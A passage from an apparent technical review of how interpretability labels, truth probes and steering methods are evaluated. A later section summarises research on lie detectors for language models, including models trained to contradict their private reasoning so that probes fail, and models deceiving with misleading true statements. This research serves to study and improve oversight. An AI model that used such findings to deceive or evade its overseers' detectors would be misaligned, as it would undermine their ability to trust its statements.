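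The neuron labels score higher than the labels for the smaller autoencoder on the generative measure but lower on both recognition measures. Two studies that each used only one kind of test would therefore disagree about whether neurons or the autoencoder's features are easier to describe. Enlarging the autoencoder lowers clarity the most. For the labels on Neuronpedia, clarity fell from 0.43 to 0.29 between the smaller autoencoder and the larger one, while responsiveness fell only from 0.67 to 0.64. Puri and colleagues suggest that a larger autoencoder divides concepts more finely, so a slightly inaccurate label that still works for a feature of the smaller autoencoder no longer produces text that activates the feature in the larger one.

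### Labels with high simulation scores

Simulation is a recognition test, so a label with a high simulation score can still fail a generative test. Puri and colleagues checked this by comparing all of Transluce's labels for 1,000 neurons of Llama 3.1 8B with the 10% that had the highest simulation scores. The top 10% scored only marginally higher on clarity and responsiveness, and lower on purity. They should have been clearly better on all three if simulation measured a label's overall quality.

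The Bryony label is in this set, with a simulation score of 0.77. Puri and colleagues think the cause is how Transluce made its labels. Transluce trained its label-writing model on descriptions selected for high simulation scores, which may have led it to leave out other things that activate a neuron. Puri and colleagues' own labels for the same neurons had slightly lower clarity but much higher responsiveness and purity. The top tenth of 1,000 neurons is only about 100 labels, so small differences between the groups deserve little weight, but a large improvement would have been visible.

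Huang and colleagues had earlier found a similar gap. They tested a random sample of 300 of OpenAI's GPT-2 XL labels with a simulation score of at least 0.8. The labels' mean F1 was 0.56 on GPT-3.5's sentences and the corpus text combined.

Bad test sentences do not explain the low score. Huang and colleagues checked the sentences by hand, found more than 95% of them valid, and removed those that were wrong or ambiguous. Most of the mistakes involved labels about spelling, which GPT-3.5 handled badly because it reads tokens rather than letters. For these labels, they used a program to decide which words fit. They also tested labels on randomly chosen neurons, and the F1 was zero. The original labels therefore carried information about their neurons, though much less than their simulation scores suggested.

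Some of the labels have obvious errors. A neuron labelled "days of the week" was active in a sentence about Wednesday and in one about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence, but not in one about Thursday. Another, labelled as responding to four-digit years, was active on 1959 but not on 2003.

Huang and colleagues explain how such a label can still get a perfect simulation score. Suppose a neuron activates only on "2000" and its label is "years 2000 and 2001", so half of what the label covers is wrong. The five fragments with the strongest activations will all contain "2000", so the mistake can lower the score only if "2001" turns up in one of the five random ones. If a share q of the fragments in the corpus contain "2001", the probability that at least one of the five random fragments does is

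1 − (1 − q)⁵ ≈ 5q

When q is one in 1,000, the test would catch the error in about 0.5% of runs. If a writer produces sentences from the label instead, about half will mention 2001, which makes the error obvious.

The study is limited evidence about generative tests in particular. The recall of 0.50 comes from corpus text, so the labels also did badly on a recognition test once the sample went beyond the strongest activations. Huang and colleagues counted every activation above zero, while the simulation score depends mostly on strong ones. They found a correlation of −0.1 between a label's F1 and its simulation score, but all 300 simulation scores were between 0.8 and 1. A range that narrow would hide most of any relationship, so the correlation does not show that simulation scores are useless for telling good labels from bad ones in the full set.

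### Optimised images

Earlier research on image models found a case in which the inputs that activate a unit most strongly are not the best guide to its behaviour. Feature visualisation starts from an image of random noise and changes the pixels step by step to increase a unit's activation. The resulting picture serves as an explanation of the unit, without any words. Because it is optimised to activate the unit, it is almost certain to pass a generative test. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) found that these optimised images almost always activated the units about ten times as strongly as the photographs that activated those units most.

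The researchers then gave people a recognition test. Each participant saw nine images that strongly activated a unit of an image classifier and nine that had the opposite effect. They had to decide which of two new photographs would activate the unit strongly. In some trials the example images were optimised, and in others they were photographs. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

Ten people who were familiar with such networks chose correctly 82% of the time with optimised images and 92% of the time with photographs. When they chose correctly, they were also almost four seconds faster with photographs. In a second experiment with 23 people, about half of whom had no such experience, accuracy was 72% with optimised images and 91% with photographs. Experts did no better than the others, and choosing units that looked especially easy to interpret made little difference.

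Photographs have an advantage in this task because the test images are also photographs. Borowski and colleagues accept this but argue that an explanation is meant to help people understand how a unit behaves on natural images. They also tried stopping the optimisation early, when the optimised images activated the units about as strongly as photographs did. These images hardly resembled anything meaningful, so matching activation strength did not make the two kinds of image comparable.

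Supporters of feature visualisation had also claimed that an optimised image shows only what activates a unit, whereas a photograph of a dog contains eyes, fur and usually some grass, any of which could be responsible. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) tested this claim. The researchers took a photograph that strongly activated a unit and made two copies, each with a grey or coloured square covering part of the picture. They placed the square where it reduced the activation most in one copy and least in the other. Participants saw nine example images and chose the copy they thought would activate the unit more.

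| Example images | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Optimised images | 67% |
| Photographs and other alternatives | 66% to 67% |
| None | 60% |

The 50 people in each group did about as well with optimised images as with photographs, even though this task was meant to suit optimised images. In the first task, people had done worse with optimised images. Zimmermann and colleagues found the same disadvantage outside the laboratory when they repeated a version of that task online with 260 people, who scored 84% with photographs and 65% with optimised images.

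They also compared the participants with rules that ignore the example images, like the explanation-free rules for text. Always choosing the copy whose square covered less of the main object gave 63% correct answers, as did always choosing the copy whose square hid the plainer part of the picture. Participants therefore beat these rules by at most about four percentage points, whichever kind of example image they saw.

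## Why the two tests disagree, and how to find the cause

The two tests can disagree about a label even when the judge and the writer make no mistakes. In an invented corpus of 1,000,000 snippets, suppose a feature activates on 100. A broad label fits 10,000 snippets, including 95 of the 100 active ones, while a narrow label fits only 10, all of them active.

A detection test with 100 active snippets and 100 random inactive ones gives the broad label a higher score than the narrow one. With the broad label, the judge accepts 95 of the active snippets and about one of the inactive ones, because only 9,905 of the 999,900 inactive snippets in the corpus fit the label. F1 is therefore about 0.97. But if a writer drew evenly from everything that fits the broad label, only 95 in 10,000 texts would activate the feature, a hit rate of about 1%. Every text written from the narrow label activates the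 feature, but the judge accepts only 10 of the 100 active snippets, so F1 is about 0.18.

When a test has equal numbers of active and inactive snippets, the formula for F1 becomes

F1 = 2r / (1 + r + f)

where r is the share of the active snippets that fit the label and f is the share of the inactive ones that do. Random inactive snippets keep f close to zero for any label that fits only a small part of the corpus. F1 then depends almost entirely on r, which is recall, and Oikarinen and colleagues found that recall cannot detect a label that is too broad. The hit rate depends on a different quantity, the share of the label set that activates the feature.

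Suppose the tester replaces the random inactive snippets with 100 near misses that all fit the broad label. Then f rises from 0.01 to 1, and F1 falls to about 0.64, slightly below the score from accepting every snippet.

| Inactive snippets in the test | F1, broad label | F1, narrow label |
|---|---|---|
| 100 random | 0.97 | 0.18 |
| 50 random, 50 near misses | 0.77 | 0.18 |
| 100 near misses | 0.64 | 0.18 |
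| All 999,900 in the corpus | 0.02 | 0.18 |

Much of the disagreement about the broad label therefore came from the choice of inactive text. The broad label does badly on both tests when the inactive text consists of near misses, and F1 ranks the two labels in the same order as the hit rate when it is computed on the whole corpus. Changing the inactive text doesn't help the narrow label, because its low F1 comes from the 90 active snippets it leaves out.

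Picking near misses because they fit one label biases a comparison against it, since every one of them is a false positive for that label by design. To compare labels fairly, a tester should pick near misses by subject before reading any label, and report r and f separately.

*Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language* (2025) shows how a small f can lead to many false positives in practice. It replaced the activations of 32,768 units in a transcoder, which is similar to a sparse autoencoder, with a language model's predictions from the units' labels. Only 32 of the units are active at a time, so even if the predictions are right for 99% of the inactive units, they wrongly mark about 320 as active, ten times the number that really are. Calibrating the predictions removed enough false positives to preserve some of the model's performance, but it also set some truly active units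 to zero. Labels with higher detection scores led to fewer errors of both kinds, so the scores helped to rank the labels, even though the labels were not good enough for this use.

### A strong core and a weaker periphery

The broad label in the example describes the feature poorly. But the tests sometimes rank two labels differently even when both are reasonable, as Pepper and colleagues' account of core and periphery predicts.

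We can illustrate the account with their feature for names and some invented numbers. Suppose the corpus contains 42 snippets in which an assistant asks for the user's name, and 40 of them activate the feature. Another 1,200 snippets request or provide a name in some other way, and 60 of those activate it.

| Label | Snippets that fit | Active snippets that fit | F1, random inactive text | Hit rate, even draws |
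|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The assistant is asking for the user's name" | 42 | 40 | 0.57 | 95% |
| "The person's name is being requested or provided" | 1,242 | 100 | 1.00 | 8% |

Adding the periphery to the label brings in 60 more active snippets and 1,140 more inactive ones. The active snippets raise the detection test's F1, and the inactive ones barely lower it because so few of them turn up in a random sample. The same broadening makes the hit rate drop sharply. A fuller label would state that the feature activates on nearly all requests for the user's name and occasionally on other exchanges about names.

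Intruder detection gives some independent evidence for this account, since it uses no labels. Paulo and Belrose found that accuracy was up to 20% higher on the strongest tenth of activations than on the weakest tenth. Accuracy on the weakest tenth was still well above chance, and for the most interpretable features it stayed above 75%, so the weak activations of those features are not just noise.

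In the variant where all five passages activate the feature, Llama 3.1 70b did much better than guessing at finding a weak passage among four strong ones. But it found a strong passage among four weak ones only about 13% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Perhaps the strong passage is such a clear example of what the weak ones have in common that the judge picks one of the odder weak ones instead. That would fit a feature with a core of typical cases surrounded by less typical ones, though the results are averages over the features of one small model.

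To check a label, the tester can calculate recall separately for each tenth of the activation range. A label that names only the core will cover most of the strongest passages and few of the weakest.

### Several unrelated triggers

A label that names one of several unrelated triggers scores about the same as a label that names only the core. Zhang and Wang describe a hypothetical feature that responds to both Socrates and Los Angeles. If half of its active passages mentioned each, the label "mentions of Socrates" would have a hit rate near 100%, a recall of 0.5 and an F1 of 0.67.

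The activations on the passages the judge rejects can distinguish the two causes. If the label names only the core, these activations are weak. If the label leaves out another trigger, some rejected passages will activate as strongly as the accepted ones, and a reader will usually see that they share a subject of their own.

Puri and colleagues allow a feature to respond to unrelated topics, as long as its label describes all of them. The label "Mentions of Socrates or Los Angeles" would pass both tests. Other features have too many triggers to list. One of theirs responds strongly to the word "each" but also to many general, unrelated words, and its label scored low on both clarity and purity. Clarity is probably low because those general words are common in the control text, so that text activates the feature too.

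They also give an example of a label so broad that it scored low on both recognition measures, responsiveness and purity. Random text can reveal that a label is too broad when the label fits a large part of the corpus. For example, a label that fits 30% of inactive text would fit about 30 of 100 random inactive snippets. The broad label in the invented example fits only 1% of the corpus, so random text did not reveal the error.

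### The writer, the label or the feature

The broad label's 1% hit rate assumed that a writer draws evenly from the label set. Real writers favour typical cases, so the rate could be high if the 95 active snippets were the most typical of the 10,000, or zero if they were all unusual, as with the belt idiom.

Even when the texts fit the label, the hit rate may be low either because the label is too broad or because the feature is unreliable and stays inactive on inputs it should respond to. Puri and colleagues found a cluster of autoencoder features with low clarity but moderate to high responsiveness and purity, and attributed it to imprecise labels. Better label writers raised clarity, from an average of 0.50 with Llama 3.1 8B to 0.61 with GPT-4o, which gives this explanation some support. But all their test texts came from labels, so the scores alone aren't enough to tell how much of the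 remaining shortfall is due to the features.

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, separate the two explanations by leaving out the label. They measure a feature's sensitivity, the probability that it activates on text similar to its active examples, in three steps:

1. Search 2 million tokens of text for passages that activate the feature, and keep 15 of them. Ten have the highest activations, and the other five come from a random draw weighted towards stronger ones. Each passage consists of the active token and the ten tokens on either side.
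2. Give the 15 passages to GPT-4.1-mini with the active tokens marked. Ask it to write new passages that keep what the examples have in common and vary only in the ways that the examples vary.
3. Run ten of the new passages through the model. The feature's sensitivity score is the share that activate it.

When Tian and colleagues added an automated label to the prompt, the new passages were less likely to activate the feature. They think the labels were sometimes too general.

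If passages written from the examples activate a feature but passages written from the label don't, the feature is reliable and the problem is the label or how the writer used it. If neither set activates the feature, rewording the label is unlikely to help.

Two filters limit which features are tested. A feature must have at least 15 active passages in the 2 million tokens, which excludes rare features. It must also still activate on at least 90% of its passages after they are shortened, because some features depend on words more than ten tokens back. These filters removed 51% of the features in autoencoders with about 65,000 features, and 79% in those with about a million. The results therefore describe fairly common features that need little context.

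### Interpretable features with low sensitivity

The main results concern one autoencoder with about a million features, trained on Gemma 2 2B. Tian and colleagues sampled 10,000 of its features, and 2,061 passed the filters. They compared sensitivity with an automated interpretability score, which comes from a recognition test. Most features had high sensitivity. But of the 1,347 features with interpretability scores of at least 0.9, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 of those had 0.2 or less.

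The 82 and 23 features are 6% and 2% of those that look easy to interpret. Some of the 82 may have scored low by chance, because ten passages give only a rough estimate of sensitivity. But a feature with a true sensitivity of 0.7 would score 0.2 or less about once in 600 tries, so chance explains few of the 23.

Across all 2,061 features, the correlation between sensitivity and interpretability was only 0.24. Some features had high sensitivity but low interpretability scores. When Tian and colleagues read the examples for these features, most seemed interpretable, and they attribute the low scores to noise in the recognition test.

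A low sensitivity score is meaningful only if the written passages resemble the examples. To check this, people compared single passages with a feature's active examples, without knowing where each passage came from. All the features had interpretability scores of at least 0.9.

| Passage | Number | Ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Written from the examples, but did not activate the feature | 62 | 79% "indistinguishable" |
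| Another real active passage | 24 | 83% "indistinguishable" |
| Written for a different feature | 16 | all "unrelated" or "weakly related" |

Only one of the 62 failed passages was "unrelated" to the examples. With 24 real passages for comparison, the 4-point gap has a standard error of about 9 points, so the comparison could have missed a moderate difference. Even so, bad writing can't explain most of the failures. The written passages were not copies of the examples either. A written passage and an example shared a run of five or more tokens leading up to the active word 3.1% of the time, compared with 3.7% for two real examples.

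Human raters may also miss the condition a feature depends on. If a feature responds to a subtle pattern of wording that all 15 examples share, a rater could find a new passage indistinguishable from the examples even though it lacks the pattern. The feature would then be reliable, but its rule would be hard to see. The filter on shortened passages makes it unlikely that the condition they miss lies outside the excerpt, but it could still be inside.

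The position of the trigger word in the passage also matters. In about 30% of the written passages, at most five tokens came before the word that should have activated the feature, and these passages failed more often. Of the eight features with a sensitivity of zero and an interpretability score above 0.9, three may have scored zero because their passages began with the trigger. A tester can avoid this by asking for a sentence of ordinary text before the trigger.

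Larger autoencoders had less sensitive features. Average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 for autoencoders with about 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 for those with about a million. The decline remained when Tian and colleagues changed the filter's threshold and when they adjusted for how often features activate. It also appeared in smaller autoencoders of seven different designs. At a given size, autoencoders that allowed more features to be active at once had more sensitive features.

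Even the lowest of these averages is far above the hit rates of existing labels in Pepper and colleagues' tests, which were at most about 50%. The studies used different models, and Tian and colleagues' filters removed many features that might have done badly, so the figures are not directly comparable. Still, the gap is wide enough to suggest that labels and writers cause more failed generative tests than unreliable features do.

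### Feature absorption

*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) identified and named one known cause of low sensitivity, feature absorption. It occurs when one concept always implies another. The word "short" always starts with S, so an autoencoder with separate features for "short" and "starts with S" would need both to be active on that word. Training penalises active features, and the autoencoder can reconstruct the same internal state with only one if the "short" feature also includes the direction for "starts with S". The "starts with S" feature then stays inactive on "short", even though it activates on most other words that start with S.

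Chanin and colleagues reproduced absorption with four artificial concepts, one present in 25% of inputs and the others in 5% each. When the concepts occurred independently, the autoencoder learned a separate feature for each. They then made one of the rarer concepts occur only alongside the common one. The common concept's feature stopped activating when the rarer concept was present, and the rarer concept's feature combined the directions of both concepts. Without absorption, these two features would be active 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.30 times per input on average. With absorption, they are active 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.25 times, and the reconstruction is just as good. They also prove that absorption lowers the training loss in this kind of set-up.

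The "short" example comes from a real autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B. Its "starts with S" feature identifies words that start with S with an F1 of 0.81, but it is inactive on "short", where a feature for that word activates instead. In an intervention test, switching off the "short" feature had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the word's first letter, which confirmed that this feature had taken over the role of the "starts with S" feature. After the researchers removed the "starts with S" component from the "short" feature, switching it off no longer had a significant effect.

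Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested. It was more common in larger autoencoders and in those that allow fewer features to be active at once, the same two conditions under which Tian and colleagues found lower sensitivity. Absorption may therefore explain part of that decline, but nobody has measured how much. Chanin and colleagues' measure probably misses some cases, because it requires the main feature to be completely inactive and a single other feature to take over. *SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark for sparse autoencoders, adds ways to detect partial absorption and absorption by several features together.

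Both tests can miss absorption. *SAEBench* describes a feature that activates on 95% of words starting with S but fails on an arbitrary 5%. In a generative test, texts with one S word each would activate the feature about 95% of the time, and texts with three different S words each would activate it more than 99.9% of the time. A recognition test does no better if its random inactive passages rarely contain the absorbed words.

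To find the gap, the tester can write texts that each contain one instance of the concept, and repeat every instance in several contexts. If the feature never activates on "short" but nearly always activates on the other words, absorption is a likely cause. The tester can then look for another feature that activates on "short" and whose direction overlaps with the main feature's. An exact label for the main feature would be "words starting with S, except 'short'", but the tester has to consider both features together to understand how the model represents the first letter.

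Two other patterns can look like absorption. In feature splitting, a concept divides into parts that are easy to describe. One of the autoencoders has a feature for words starting with a lowercase "l" and another for those starting with a capital "L", so a narrower label solves the problem.

Zhang and Wang describe feature sharding, in which features have a similar effect on the model but activate in different contexts. In one of their examples, one feature activates on "the" and the other on possessives such as "whose". In a sample of text, they activated 316 and 57 times respectively, but only seven times together. The label "determiners" covers both kinds of word, so it would be too broad for either feature, and texts written from it would often fail to activate the feature being tested.

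### What to test next

The combination of results narrows down the possible causes, and one more test can usually narrow them further. In the table, "pass" means scoring clearly better than the controls on enough texts to rule out luck.

| Recognition test | Generative test | Likely causes | Next test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | Pass | The label is about right; it has gaps too small to notice, such as absorbed words; or the test items give away the answers, as Chen found, and the writer copied words from the label | Score another feature's label on the same items, then try near misses and texts with one instance each |
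| Pass | Fail | The label is too broad; the writer chose unsuitable cases; or the feature is unreliable | Write texts from active examples without the label. If they activate the feature, revise the label or change the writer. If they don't, look for absorption or a hidden condition |
| Fail | Pass | The label covers only the core, or one of several triggers; or the judge made mistakes | Check the activations of the active passages that the judge rejected. Weak ones suggest a periphery, and strong ones suggest another trigger |
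| Fail | Fail | The label is wrong; or the active passages have nothing in common that a reader can notice | Run intruder detection. If judges can find the intruder, write a new label from the same passages |

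## Testing what a concept probe reads

Researchers build a concept probe to match a name they have already chosen, whereas a feature exists before anyone labels it. The probe's name can still be wrong, because its training examples may differ in more than the named concept.

To train a linear probe, researchers collect texts with and without the concept, run the model on each, and record its internal state at one layer, usually on the last token. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) study probes for truth in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*. They subtract the average state and fit the formula

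p = σ(w · h), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here h is the state that remains, a list of 4,096 numbers for Llama 3.1 8B, and w is an equally long list of weights. Training adjusts w until p is close to 1 for true statements and close to 0 for false ones. The weights are the probe's direction, and w · h measures how far a state lies along it.

"This probe classifies the test set" is a claim about one collection of texts. "This probe reads truth" is a claim about any text that can be true or false, including texts unlike the training data. Training cannot separate two properties that always agree in the examples:

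| Statement | Is it true? | Do the city and the country belong together? |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | yes | yes |
| Paris is in Australia | no | no |
| Paris is not in Australia | yes | no |
| Paris is not in France | no | yes |

A probe trained only on affirmative statements may learn either whether a statement is true or whether the names in it belong together. If it learns the latter, it will get every negated statement wrong, and testing it on held-out affirmative statements won't reveal the mistake.

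### Held-out accuracy and random labels

The usual recognition test runs the probe on held-out examples. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) used a stricter version in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*. They trained small neural network probes, rather than linear ones, on one of Meta's early LLaMA models, using true and false statements about subjects such as animals, cities and inventions. They then tested the probes on a subject left out of training. The best of ten probes in each case had an accuracy between 69% and 97%.

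A flexible enough probe can score well by memorising. To measure this, Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced control tasks in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. Their main example was part-of-speech tagging, in which the probe gives each word one of 45 tags, using the internal state of an early language model called ELMo. For the control task, they drew a random tag for every word in the vocabulary and used it wherever the word appeared. Grammar is no help with random tags, so the probe has to memorise which tag goes with which word. They then calculated

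selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real task. But the largest network is also over 90% accurate on meaningless tags, so its accuracy on the real task is weak evidence about what ELMo represents.

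Control accuracy depends on the model's state as well as on the probe. If the state makes each word easy to identify, even a simple probe can learn the random tags. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a method that scored 74% on such a control task. That score would make it the least selective of the methods compared, but other results suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that a model's state cannot contain the information needed to predict random tags.

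A tester can also design a control to test whether a probe relies on a particular cue. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether a hidden state copied from a model's written reasoning will help the model recover the right answer. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One control gives all states at the same position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 main probes beat the shuffled control, by an average of 0.284 AUC in one model and 0.263 in the other, so they detect more than position.

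A probe can be highly selective without reading the property it is named for. A supposed truth probe that reads only whether a city and a country belong together would do very well on affirmative statements and badly on random labels. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, therefore goes too far in treating high selectivity as a sign that a model encodes the named property.

A network with random weights is also a useful control, but it has the same limit. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained probes on statements about animals. Their AUC was 1.0 on Llama 3.1 8B and between 0.50 and 0.58 on the same network with random weights. The probes therefore depended on something the model had learned, which could be truth itself or a property that accompanies it.

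### How to separate a concept from its correlates

A generative test of a probe's name has four steps:

1. List the properties that vary with the concept in the training data. For truth, these might include the form of the sentence and how likely the model is to produce it.
2. Write pairs of inputs in which the concept changes while a listed property stays the same or changes in the opposite direction.
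3. Check that the model has the relevant information, for instance by asking it the question directly.
4. Run the probe on the new inputs without retraining it, and calculate the AUC.

A probe that reads the concept should have an AUC near 1 in either design. A probe that reads only the listed property will score about 0.5 if the property stays the same and near 0 if it is reversed. Reversal is more informative because an AUC near 0 suggests that the probe reads the property instead of the concept.

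### Truth probes and the word "not"

Levinstein and Herrmann ran such a test by negating statements, as in "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Probes that were 81% to 83% accurate on scientific facts were only 37% to 41% accurate on negated ones, where guessing would give about 50%. After they added the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data, accuracy on the negated facts rose only to 53% to 60%. They concluded that the original probes had probably learned some other property that was correlated with truth in the training data.

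Later work traced the failure to several causes. According to *Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024), a model represents truth along two directions in its internal state. True statements score higher than false ones along the first direction for every kind of statement, but along the second the difference reverses when the statement contains "not". A probe trained only on affirmative statements can pick up a mixture of the two. A classifier that uses both directions separated simple true statements from false ones with 94% accuracy.

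Poulis and colleagues found that which of the two directions dominates depends on the layer. They trained probes on affirmative statements about cities in Llama 3.1 8B. Between layers 4 and 10, the probes were nearly perfect on held-out affirmative statements but had an AUC of about 0 on negated ones. In the middle layers, they worked on both, so accuracy on held-out affirmative statements would not have shown which layer to use. At layer 7, the direction that reverses under negation explained about 38% of the variation related to truth, and the general direction about 10%. The two were equal at layer 12, and the general direction dominated soon after.

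Whether a probe trained on affirmative statements also works on negated ones can depend on the model. Bao and colleagues trained probes on affirmative statements about six subjects and tested them on the negated versions. The probes failed on all six subjects in Llama 2 7B, but succeeded on four in Llama 3.1 8B and on all six in the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 70B. However, they counted any AUC above 0.5 as a success, so a successful probe may have been barely better than guessing.

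Probes that handle "not" can still fail on harder statements. Poulis and colleagues tested claims such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities. A probe trained on lists of two cities had an AUC of only 0.57 on lists of five, while a probe trained on lists of five reached 0.82. The model's state therefore contained usable information that the first probe did not pick up. The results for sums with several operations are harder to interpret. Even probes trained on these sums did badly, but Poulis and colleagues did not check whether the models could do them, and a probe cannot detect an answer that the model has not computed.

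### One direction for truth, or many

*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports that truth probes trained on one task usually fail on others, and that their directions have little in common. It concludes that models have no universal representation of truth.

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) dispute this in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, arguing that a general direction can exist even if training on a single task fails to find it. In Llama 3.3 70B, probes trained on any one of five kinds of truth (definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics) worked on the other four. But they did little better than guessing (AUC of about 0.55) on lies where the model changes its answer to match the user's stated opinion, and on lies where the user has asked for false statements. A probe trained on all the data together did well on every kind of truth and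 lie.

They also explain why comparing directions can mislead. Standard cosine similarity gives equal weight to all 8,192 dimensions of the state, though the states vary mainly along fewer than 100. They weight the comparison of two directions a and b by Σ, the covariance of the states in the test data:

similarity = aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa × bᵀΣb)

This measure explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred between datasets, compared with 56% for standard cosine similarity.

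The combined probe's success is a recognition result, since every kind of text in the test also appeared in training. It shows that one direction can separate true from false across all these datasets, but not that the probe would work on a new kind of lie. Ying and colleagues warn that even broadly trained detectors may miss new kinds of lies.

### Role-play, likelihood and obedience

In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested eight earlier probes for truth, lies or deception. They collected 8,916 answers from three models, half given as ordinary assistants and half while playing a character such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They counted an answer as false if it contradicted what the model consistently says as an ordinary assistant. This definition matters because "truth" could also mean what the character believes.

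In these recordings, every false answer follows an instruction to play a character and every true one follows the standard instruction, so a probe could succeed by reading the instruction. Von Klinski and colleagues removed this cue by placing both answers after the same character instruction. They also wrote three sets of inputs that reverse a property that usually goes with truth:

- **Likelihood.** The prompt contains wrong answers to earlier questions and a scoring rule that rewards them, so a wrong answer becomes the likelier continuation.
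- **Character's belief.** The model plays somebody who privately thinks that 7 × 6 = 13 but may or may not say so.
- **Obedience.** The prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets. The true answer is "(13)", which breaks the formatting rule, and the false answer is "[11]", which follows it.

The table gives the AUC in Llama 3.3 70B for four of the earlier probes and a new one:

| What the probe was trained on | Original instructions | Same character instruction | Likelihood reversed | Belief reversed | Obedience reversed |
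|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| True statements after instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Answers to the follow-up question "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Honest and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| New probe: statements, plus questions with an instruction to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

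All four earlier probes look similar on the original recordings, but two fall below chance when both answers follow the same instruction. On the obedience test, seven of the eight earlier probes scored below 0.5. The eighth scored 0.956 on that test but 0.000 on the belief test, so it does not read truth either.

The new probe's perfect scores are partly by design, because its training data already separated truth from likelihood and obedience. The 0.976 on role-play is better evidence, since the training data contained no characters. Von Klinski and colleagues think many more such correlates probably exist and say their probe might fail because of them. In another model, Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on all three reversed sets but scored only 0.171 on role-play with the same instruction, so some other property must have caused the low score.

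Cooney (2026), who introduced the "Did you lie?" probe, varied which model lies rather than the prompt's wording. *Did you lie?* covers 31 open-weights models. When a prompt induces the lie, its detectors work better on more capable models. But both activation probes did much worse on 13 models trained to say the opposite of what they wrote in their private reasoning. Cooney concludes that current detectors cannot support confident claims about what a model believes.

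Even a perfect truth probe would miss deception that uses true statements. In *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, Berger (2026) shows that some models can reliably deceive with statements that are misleading but not false. Tests of a probe labeled "deception" should therefore include misleading true statements.

### Pushing the model along the probe's direction

An intervention test asks whether the probe's direction also affects what the model writes. The usual method, steering, adds a multiple of the direction to the model's state while it generates text:

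h′ = h + αw

The tester chooses the steering strength α and checks whether the concept appears in the output. *AxBench*, by Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), compares methods on detection and steering, using 500 concepts for each of two layers in Gemma 2 2B and 9B. The concepts come from labels of autoencoder features.

For each concept, a language model wrote texts that contain it. Each method had 144 training examples and about 72 test examples. The test also included near misses, which use a related word in a different sense. For steering, each method had to bring the concept into responses to ten ordinary instructions. Wu and colleagues tried 14 strengths, chose the best one on five instructions, and scored it on the other five. A language model rated each response from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept (c), relevance to the instruction (i) and fluency (f). The overall score is the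 harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a zero on any rating gives 0. A low score can therefore mean either that the concept did not appear or that steering damaged the response in some other way.

| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between average states with and without the concept | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
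| ReFT-r1, trained for detection and steering together | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting a language model | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Autoencoder feature that detects the concept best | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Counting words in the text | 0.914 | not applicable |
| Autoencoder feature the concept came from | 0.695 | 0.165 |

The first three methods are equally good at detection, but ReFT-r1's steering score is more than five times the linear probe's. Choosing an autoencoder feature for its detection score raised the AUC from 0.695 to 0.917 and slightly lowered the steering score. A detection score of 0.94 may prove little, since the word-counting baseline scores 0.914 without using the model's internal state. It scores this high because texts written to contain a concept tend to share vocabulary.

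A later paper, *Steering LLMs?* by Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), qualifies these results. They matched autoencoder features to the tags that people give their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and discarded features that had little effect on the model's output. The remaining features steered almost as well as LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning that scored 0.615 in *AxBench*, but not as well as prompting. Because they kept only the best matches between features and tags, their results show that some features steer well, but not that every concept has such a feature.

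*Retrieval is Enough* (2026) reports closer agreement between detection and steering, with the methods ranking the same way on both tests. An AI agent wrote 25 minimal-pair sentences for each of ten *AxBench* concepts, and each concept's direction was the difference between average states. Minimal pairs hold most other properties fixed, which may have produced cleaner directions, but ten concepts are too few to be sure.

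### Why a good detector can steer badly

The best direction for detecting a concept can differ from the direction in which the concept changes the state. Suppose that two numbers in a model's state are

a = x + n and b = n

where x is the strength of the concept and n is an unrelated property, such as how formal the text is. Formality obscures the concept in a, but subtracting b removes it, since a − b = x. The ideal detector therefore has the direction (1, −1). But a stronger concept changes only a, so the concept's own direction is (1, 0).

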